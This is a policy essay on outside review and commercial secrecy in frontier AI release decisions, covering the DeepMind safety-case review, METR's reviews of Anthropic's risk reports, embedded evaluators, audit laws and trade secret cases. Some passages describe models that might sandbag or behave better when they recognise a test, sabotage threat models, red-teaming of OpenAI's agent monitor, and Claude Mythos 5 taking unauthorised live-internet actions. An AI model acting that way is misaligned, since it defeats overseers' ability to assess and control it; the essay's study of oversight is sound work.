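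The six reviewers came from City St George's, University of London, and two AI governance groups, the Arcadia Impact taskforce and SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, for a combined total of roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield had helped create the review method, Assurance 2.0, so he had some interest in showing that it worked.

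The reviewers relied on what DeepMind had published, mainly the safety case, the company's safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

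DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. If severe harm really requires both, showing that a model lacks either one is enough. But even perfect tests of these abilities don't establish that a model is safe if it can cause severe harm without them.

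The reviewers therefore focused on whether a model needs both. DeepMind had compared the model to an employee and reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers looked for people who had done severe damage under ordinary oversight and found two cases. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a routine change got past the normal controls without anyone needing stealth.

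CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight. DeepMind's safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight lost less than half of the $1 billion. Both cases were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a company would examine a change more closely if it suspected sabotage, though a saboteur might well choose a change that looks like an honest mistake.

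To judge how much DeepMind's tests proved, the reviewers then asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. They considered the results moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached much the same verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose.

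DeepMind had also left parts of the safety case unspecified. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in use. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also hadn't explained what would make the case expire. That omission is serious because the argument depends on the model being weak at certain things, and developers work to improve some of those abilities because they make a product more useful.

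None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers ran no tests of their own, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's wish to show that it was safe. They praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and for stating its argument more openly than most developers do, and they said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

They recommended that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm they have in mind, describe the system and its users, and explain how long the conclusion should hold. Reviewers should work out for themselves how a model could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis, so they don't pick up its blind spots. If a developer must keep some evidence secret, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

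Barrett and colleagues also thought that a closer exchange with DeepMind would have saved them work, because they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing parts. Instead, they spent much of their time working out what DeepMind might have had in its files.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR the full draft of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic answered METR's questions in a shared chat channel, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions in March.

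METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it finds significant problems with the reasoning for three of the report's four general claims. One of these is that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was unsure about this because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

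METR also objected to a staff survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

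METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released Opus 4.6. METR's agreement is therefore a better guide to how safe the model looked in March than to whether Anthropic had good enough reasons to release it in February.

In May, METR (2026) assessed another Anthropic argument, that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. The evaluators agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests. Based on Anthropic's report alone, they would probably have disagreed. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

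### What METR said about the redactions

Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR read all five and considered how much each covered, whether the stated reason for cutting it was right, whether the cut fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's main disagreements.

Anthropic labelled four of the five cuts as intellectual property. METR thought one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added "operational security". METR judged that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm. The cut material had little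 influence on METR's conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) had also found the redactions justified on balance.

METR's review is useful to readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a company has labelled a cut honestly. But METR judged only the passages Anthropic had marked as cut. It didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included other things it told METR privately.

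Some of those were relevant to the risk. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR was largely reassured to hear that people had then done a basic check of the tasks the scan had missed. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The model probably did worse than Anthropic had reported, which made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic had told METR about both problems privately and hadn't mentioned them in the draft report, but METR disclosed them in its review.

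METR also had to submit its own review to Anthropic, which could redact or veto it. Anthropic didn't use either power in full, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have asked about the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

METR accepted weaker terms for a pilot that covered several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so a company with bad results could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the pilot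 wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

### What makes a review worth having

These reviews differed in how much the reviewers saw and what they could publish. The reviewer's independence matters at least as much, and the best evidence on that comes from outside AI. In Gujarat, India, factories had to choose and pay private firms to audit their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories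 then polluted less.

A biased reviewer would be harder to catch in AI than in pollution testing, because a judgement about AI risk, unlike a pollution reading, often has no right answer that someone else can check. Reviewers could also be biased by their need for access, not just by payment. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which should make it easier to do without any one company's money, but it still needs companies to let it in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, in a report The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

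Reuters' account of the Hugging Face investigation supports her claim. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

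Time is a constraint too. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments. Six people working full-time could do that in roughly three weeks, which would fit within the 30 days the US government asks for, but only if the developer had its argument ready at the start and nobody needed a second round.

A review changes little if the developer can ignore it. Anthropic answered METR's questions about Opus 4.6 and revised its report, which allowed METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. No rule required Anthropic to do either, or to explain why it left the remaining objections unresolved.

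The main reviewers compare as follows:

| Reviewer | Who decides whether a review takes place | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The developer, under a voluntary agreement | Unreleased models, sometimes with weaker safeguards | The US government |
| UK AISI | The developer | The models it submits, sometimes without their safeguards | UK AISI, which needs developers to keep taking part |
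| METR and Redwood, after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Transcripts and staff, over six days | The two groups, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, which must approve the review |

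Neither government body depends on developers for money, but CAISI is subject to political pressure. SecureWorld reported that CAISI's director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis.

The two governments used to publish more. In 2024 their institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and then published the results, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The results showed that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks and that testers could get answers its safeguards should have blocked. In 2026 CAISI's tests played a part in clearing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the public saw no results.

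### Anthropic and the British institute

A developer can also decline to be tested. On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic hadn't submitted its latest model to UK AISI. The news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

UK AISI had no power to insist. It had also just had an awkward episode with Anthropic, reporting on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its cyber safeguards. Outside testing can evidently cause harm, and a developer might reasonably want a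 tester to fix its procedures first. The timing alone doesn't show that this was Anthropic's reason.

A missing test is easy to overlook. If a developer listed in each system card which outside bodies had tested the model, which had tested the previous one, and why any had dropped out, readers could learn about missing tests without relying on news reports.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

Three days after that report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and spoke of "editorial independence".

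Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It did want to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

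More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

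This is a clear improvement on METR's terms in February, when Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom later. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, has also signed up to evaluate models, and its partnership is at an early stage.

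Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compared its six independent evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel wasn't perfect. One large difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

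METR's next two reviews, both of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, show how much access matters. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October but followed the older terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, described their work as relatively lightweight, and were still subject to a veto, though Anthropic made no redactions.

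For the second, published on 5 November, Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

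Supporters of embedding had hoped for this kind of finding. A company has an interest in deciding that its models are still under a threshold, and someone with access to the company's data publicly doubted that conclusion. But the review came out nearly four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released several models in the meantime.

OpenAI has also given outsiders access for a shorter project. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The project tested one safeguard and did not set up a standing team that could see the company's release decisions.

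### Audit laws and the White House accord

Under all of these arrangements, the developer decides whether to have a review and who carries it out. Lawmakers could require a review, and perhaps also prevent the developer from choosing the reviewer.

Illinois SB 315, due to take effect in 2027, adds independent audits to the duties of frontier developers. People in Illinois could at best learn from a compliance audit whether a company had done what it said it would. If the auditor of Heron's developer published its findings, readers might learn that the company had skipped a promised test, but a certificate alone would give them only another bare assurance, this time from the auditor. They would not learn in either case whether 20% was a safe limit.

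Under the text of California's SB 813 that its sponsor put forward in 2025, the state's Attorney General would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries and damage. The certifiers would report to the legislature each year, largely in aggregate. The public could therefore learn that a model had a certificate and how certification was going in general, but not why a certifier had approved that model. The protection from lawsuits makes this more troubling, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can get a company's internal records.

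AB 1405, another California measure from 2025, would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints of misconduct. People could look up who had audited a company and whether that auditor was registered, but the register wouldn't contain the audit's findings. Registration alone also wouldn't stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, which was the problem in Gujarat.

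State rules of this kind may not last. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden much of state AI law.

The White House Accord of September 2026 also calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Each company can therefore decide with the external auditor it hires what to examine and what, if anything, to publish. A company could keep its promise without sharing the audit with anyone outside its board.

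### Can review replace publication?

Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help attackers, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and then tell the public what they concluded. One could even argue that a good reviewer makes publication unnecessary. Few people will read a 186-page risk report, and those who do can't check most of it, whereas METR can.

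But the public then has to trust METR, and needs grounds for doing so. A reviewer's verdict is itself a decision about whether a model is safe enough, or whether the case for its safety is sound. As with the developer's decision, readers need to know what standard the reviewer applied, what evidence it saw, and how it judged the evidence against the standard.

An outside reviewer's conclusion can mislead readers if it is published without the reasons behind it. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied on other evidence. If METR had published only its conclusion, Anthropic could have truthfully quoted the agreement, and readers would have taken it as support for the report.

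Reviewers also make mistakes, and readers can find them only if the reasons are public. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case published both Knight Capital's loss and their own threshold for severe harm, so readers can see that the loss falls below the threshold. Their review was possible in that form only because DeepMind had made its safety case public. They came across it and decided to test it without a commission from DeepMind, which is a kind of scrutiny that a company can't arrange or call off.

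Review can still replace publishing particular details. A reader can use METR's judgement that the five passages Anthropic cut hardly affected its conclusions without seeing their text, but needs an account from METR of what kind of material it saw, who could change its report, and where it disagreed. METR gave that account for the February review, including Anthropic's veto over it. CAISI published no such account of its tests on Fable 5.

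## Commercial confidentiality

When Anthropic cut passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6, it mostly gave intellectual property as the reason. The disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU also let developers withhold material from the public on commercial grounds. Developers have an interest in withholding as much as they can on these grounds, because a company can lose money by revealing either a valuable training method or a failed test. Trade secret law protects the training method, but its purpose isn't to spare companies the bad publicity of a failed test.

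### Applying the trade secret test

Information counts as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. People who could profit from it must not generally know it or be able to find it out easily by fair means. It must have economic value because they don't know it. Its owner must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The conditions in US federal law, California law and the EU's trade secrets directive are worded differently but are largely the same in substance.

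Developers can usually meet the last condition with confidentiality agreements and limits on who sees a file. The condition about value excludes more. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the appeals court in Washington considered which commercial harms justified withholding a company's information from a FOIA request. It counted harm from competitors using the information, but not harm from embarrassing publicity. FOIA's commercial exemption no longer depends on that test, but the distinction is still useful for sorting the contents of a release decision:

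| Part of the decision | Would a rival gain from learning it? | Is it really secret? | Likely a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and exact mix of data | Yes, it could build a better model for less | Usually | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | Somewhat, because it suggests costs and strategy | Partly; a model covered by SB 53 must have used more than $10^{26}$ operations | The exact figure, perhaps |
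| Safeguard design | Yes, it could copy a good filter | The details usually are | The details, but not how often the safeguard works |
| Test scores | A little before launch, less afterwards | Often not, since companies advertise them | Seldom after launch |
| Known failures | Only if they save it work | Usually | Failed experiments, but seldom faults in the finished model |
| Reasoning of the decision | Very little | Often | A detailed method, perhaps; the reasons themselves, seldom |
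| Dissent within the company | Hardly ever | Usually | No |

Failures are the hardest results to classify as confidential or not. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, tried six filters and five didn't work. A list of the five would save a rival time, and courts can protect such "negative know-how". But learning that Heron solved 30% of its intrusion tasks when given better tools would save a rival no work. The rival could quote the figure in an advertisement, but it would then profit from customers' reaction to the truth rather than from the developer's research.

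Staff may speak less freely if they expect to read their objections in the news, which is a good reason for companies to leave out dissenters' names. Heron's developer could still report that two of seven committee members wanted to delay the release, and why, without telling a competitor anything useful.

The statement of reasons that Heron's developer published doesn't appear to contain any trade secrets, even in its justification of the 20% limit. Trade secrets are more likely to be in the supporting evidence, such as details of the tools the testers built or how the company trained the model.

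### Waymo's permit file

Courts have seldom had to apply the test to the approval of an AI system, but a California case came close. In September 2021, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, a permit to deploy its vehicles on public streets. Someone then requested the application file. The DMV let Waymo redact what it considered secret, and Techwire reported that the redactions completely hid some of the DMV's questions. A regulator's question can contain a company's secret, but redacting the whole question also hides the regulator's concern.

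The requester objected to some of the redactions, and Waymo withdrew a few. The DMV then said it would release everything unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued in January 2022. The material included Waymo's internal processes for assessing and fixing the circumstances that led to collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022). These processes are close to the reasoning behind a safety decision, since they concern how the company decides what went wrong and whether it has fixed it.

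Waymo won a preliminary injunction on 22 February, as O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) confirms. In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the judge thought Waymo was very likely to win because it had explained in detail, under oath, why it needed the redactions. Under California law, the owner of a trade secret can refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice", and nobody had offered evidence of either.

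Nobody had offered any because nobody argued the other side. The DMV filed a notice that it didn't oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) called a key factor. The judge also found that temporarily withholding the material would harm neither the DMV nor the requester, partly because no one had told her that the information was urgent, whereas refusing the injunction would greatly harm Waymo. A road-safety group might have argued that it is unjust to hide how a company deals with collisions on public streets. The ruling is therefore weak support for the claim that safety reasoning is a trade secret, though it does show that a company can keep such reasoning private for a time if the regulator doesn't oppose it.

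### xAI's suit over training data

California defended disclosure in its dispute with xAI. The state's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a developer whose generative AI is available to Californians to post documentation about its training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In a later motion, xAI said the law gave competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

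The table above suggests that xAI has a good claim to trade secret protection for its exact mix of data. But the law requires only a high-level summary. To argue that the state was taking its property, xAI had to show that the specific information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. In early March 2026 a federal judge found xAI's argument too abstract and refused to block the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could bring the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not whether the law was constitutional.

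xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

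Anthropic and OpenAI have already posted summaries of their training data, as the legal commentator Julius Hattingh points out. That makes it harder for xAI to argue that any summary would be ruinous. But the summaries may do little harm because they contain little detail. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's model, trained on her drawings might find the name of a dataset and when it was collected, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Requiring less detail weakens a company's claim to secrecy, but the public also learns less.

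### What PTC Therapeutics had to show

In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice explained how specific a company's objection to disclosure has to be. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had already approved PTC's drug when another drug company asked for its clinical study report, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. PTC therefore had more reason than most to fear that a rival would use the report. The agency reviewed it, removed some passages and decided to release the rest.

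PTC lost because it hadn't done the equivalent work. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), before the agency decides, a company must identify the passages that worry it and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them. It must also show how disclosure would be likely to harm its commercial interests in a concrete and reasonably foreseeable way. A general claim that others might misuse the data isn't enough. PTC couldn't repair its case with later witness statements, because the courts judge the agency's decision on what the agency knew at the time. The *Chenery* rule similarly holds American agencies to their original grounds.

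PTC also claimed that even the published facts in the report were valuable once collected in one place. The Court rejected the argument that such a collection would give a competitor a "roadmap" for developing its own product faster, according to Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*. An AI developer could make the same claim about a safety report, which may combine many facts that are harmless to disclose individually.

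The ruling is a limited victory for openness. The medicines agency had chosen to examine the report and defend its release, but the Court left EU bodies free to presume that a whole category of documents is confidential. If the AI Office chose to apply such a presumption to developers' safety reports, a requester couldn't use this ruling to insist on a passage-by-passage review. In all three disputes, the outcome depended a good deal on whether a public body was willing to defend disclosure.

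### Would disclosure do wider harm?

Companies also argue that commercial secrecy benefits everyone. They say that if they had to disclose more, rivals would copy them, investors would put less money into new technology, and companies would tell the government less.

Rivals would copy a good training method. They would gain much less from the reasons for a release, and the public might benefit if they copied the safety measures those reasons describe. If a competitor adopts Heron's 20% limit, one more model has a limit. If it copies Heron's filter, a second model is protected, although the developer that paid for the research may be less willing to fund the next filter. The risk of copying is therefore a good reason to keep a safeguard's design confidential, but not to hide whether the safeguard works.

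Waymo argued in its suit that disclosure would deter investment and have a "chilling effect across the industry" (Slashdot). The judge didn't need to examine that claim. Anthropic's experience suggests that disclosing risks doesn't deter investors. In November 2026, three months after publishing its partly alarming Risk Report, it raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Anthropic chose what to put in that report and withheld its most valuable methods, so its success doesn't show that investors would tolerate the loss of trade secrets.

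The comparison with drug companies is imperfect here too, because they have a period of protection that AI developers lack. For some years after the EU approves a new drug, makers of generic copies can't rely on the original company's trial data, even if they can read it. If an AI developer reveals a training method that it hasn't patented, competitors can use it immediately.

The claim that companies would tell the government less is the hardest to test. It makes little sense where the law requires a report. Waymo, for example, couldn't have got its permit without answering the DMV's questions. But a company that expects publication can still answer more guardedly or put less in writing, which is a reasonable argument for keeping some compulsory reports confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*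 explains that California keeps incident reports confidential and tells officials who share them to consider the risk to trade secrets.

Regulators can lose access to voluntary reports more easily than to required ones. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court in Washington let the US nuclear regulator withhold safety reports that an industry group had given it on condition of confidentiality. The judges wanted to protect the government's supply of such information, even though the regulator could have demanded the reports. But they relied on a prediction about how companies would behave, and the group never had to show what it would do if the reports were published.

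Aviation provides some evidence for both confidentiality and publication. Since 1976, pilots and others have sent NASA more than a million confidential reports of safety problems. Confidentiality clearly matters to the people who report, but they keep doing so even though NASA publishes many of the reports with the names removed. The comparison with AI is limited, because pilots mostly fear punishment rather than the loss of trade secrets, and it is hard to make a report about a frontier model anonymous when so few companies build one.

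The most direct evidence from AI is that Anthropic kept submitting models to the American testing body after that body and its British counterpart published weaknesses in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024. This counts against the idea that developers will stop submitting models as soon as a tester publishes something unflattering. It isn't conclusive, because it is only one company's behaviour, and especially because the American body has stopped publishing.

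### Secrecy by contract

Non-disclosure agreements can also prevent a developer from publishing information. Developers usually sign them when they license data from other companies or hire outside evaluators. These agreements can cover far more than trade secrets, so an evaluator that finds an embarrassing fault may have to keep quiet about it even if no rival could use the information. Confidentiality can also protect the evaluator, whose private test questions become useless once they appear in training data.

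Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, describes how such agreements can conflict with SB 53. The act explicitly lets a developer redact its own trade secrets, but not a supplier's, so the developer would have to argue that another law requires it to protect the supplier's information. It may breach the agreement if it redacts too little, or violate the act if it redacts too much. The right to redact covers only published documents, so a summary of internal risks sent to California's Office of Emergency Services could contain a supplier's secrets.

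Most non-disclosure agreements make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. But Martinez notes that some disclosures under SB 53 are optional, and the usual exception probably doesn't cover them. This matters for statements of reasons, because California doesn't require developers to explain why they released a model. Heron's developer could lawfully report that an outside firm repeated its tests, but its contract might stop it from explaining how the firm's results affected the decision.

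Martinez recommends that companies write specific exceptions for safety disclosures into their agreements and consider giving each other notice before they disclose. They could go further and agree, before testing starts, that either side may publish the result and its effect on the release. A restrictive contract is a weak excuse for a developer's silence if the developer drafted it.

### What a listed company has to tell investors

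Securities law can push a company to disclose more. Once a company sells shares to the public, it can't mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. In the study of FDA refusal letters, companies with US-traded shares disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed almost none.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Risk factors took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers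 Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reported Anthropic's warning that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft that was more specific about the evidence. The draft called models' potential awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Readers learn little about that commercial pressure from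 system cards, though it is relevant to how far they should trust the judgement calls.

These passages describe how release decisions in general might go wrong, but not why Anthropic considered a particular model safe enough, which standard it applied or who approved it. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to list every danger but little reason to rank them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger despite its length, mentioning existential risk only briefly.

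He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone and that the industry would have to slow down together. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The two positions may be compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay an unsafe model but not slow down in general. Investors who relied on the promise would still find it hard to enforce, because courts often treat such general assurances as too vague to mislead anyone.

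Investors can sue more easily over a half-truth than over silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule, but leaving out a fact can if the omission makes a company's other statements misleading. If Heron's developer were listed and told investors about the 14% score but not the 30%, they might have a claim. Warnings can also mislead. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet for warning that a security problem might happen when, they alleged, the company had already found one. A developer that warns it may discover dangerous abilities after release might face a similar claim if it has already discovered some.

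A company can respond to these rules by giving more accurate reasons or fewer reasons. Its lawyers may prefer a vague account, since investors can't easily prove it false. Securities law also covers only what matters to investors, so a company may have no duty to disclose a risk its model poses to outsiders if that risk is unlikely to cost the company much.

### What partial remedies leave unknown

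Most disputes over commercial secrecy concern a few details, so a developer can often protect those and still publish the rest of its reasons. If the developer has to explain its redactions, as SB 53 requires, readers can object when it withholds its reasons for a release as a trade secret. But they can't tell whether a plausible explanation is accurate, or what the developer left out without marking a redaction.

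An outsider who has read the missing passages can check the labels, as METR did for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has also been able since April 2026 to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This approval power makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer. Readers still don't know what the passages contain and have to rely on the reviewer's judgment of what is important.

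Developers can also give a range in place of an exact value. Heron's developer might report a score "between 10% and 15%", which shows that the model is under the 20% limit. But if users raised Heron's success rate by half, the model would stay under the limit only if its original score was below

$$\frac{20\%}{1.5} \approx 13.3\%$$

The reported range includes scores on both sides of that figure, so readers can't tell whether the margin is big enough. The developer could solve this by also reporting whether the adjusted score stays under the limit. It should set the ranges before testing, because otherwise it could choose a wide one afterwards to hide a score close to the limit.

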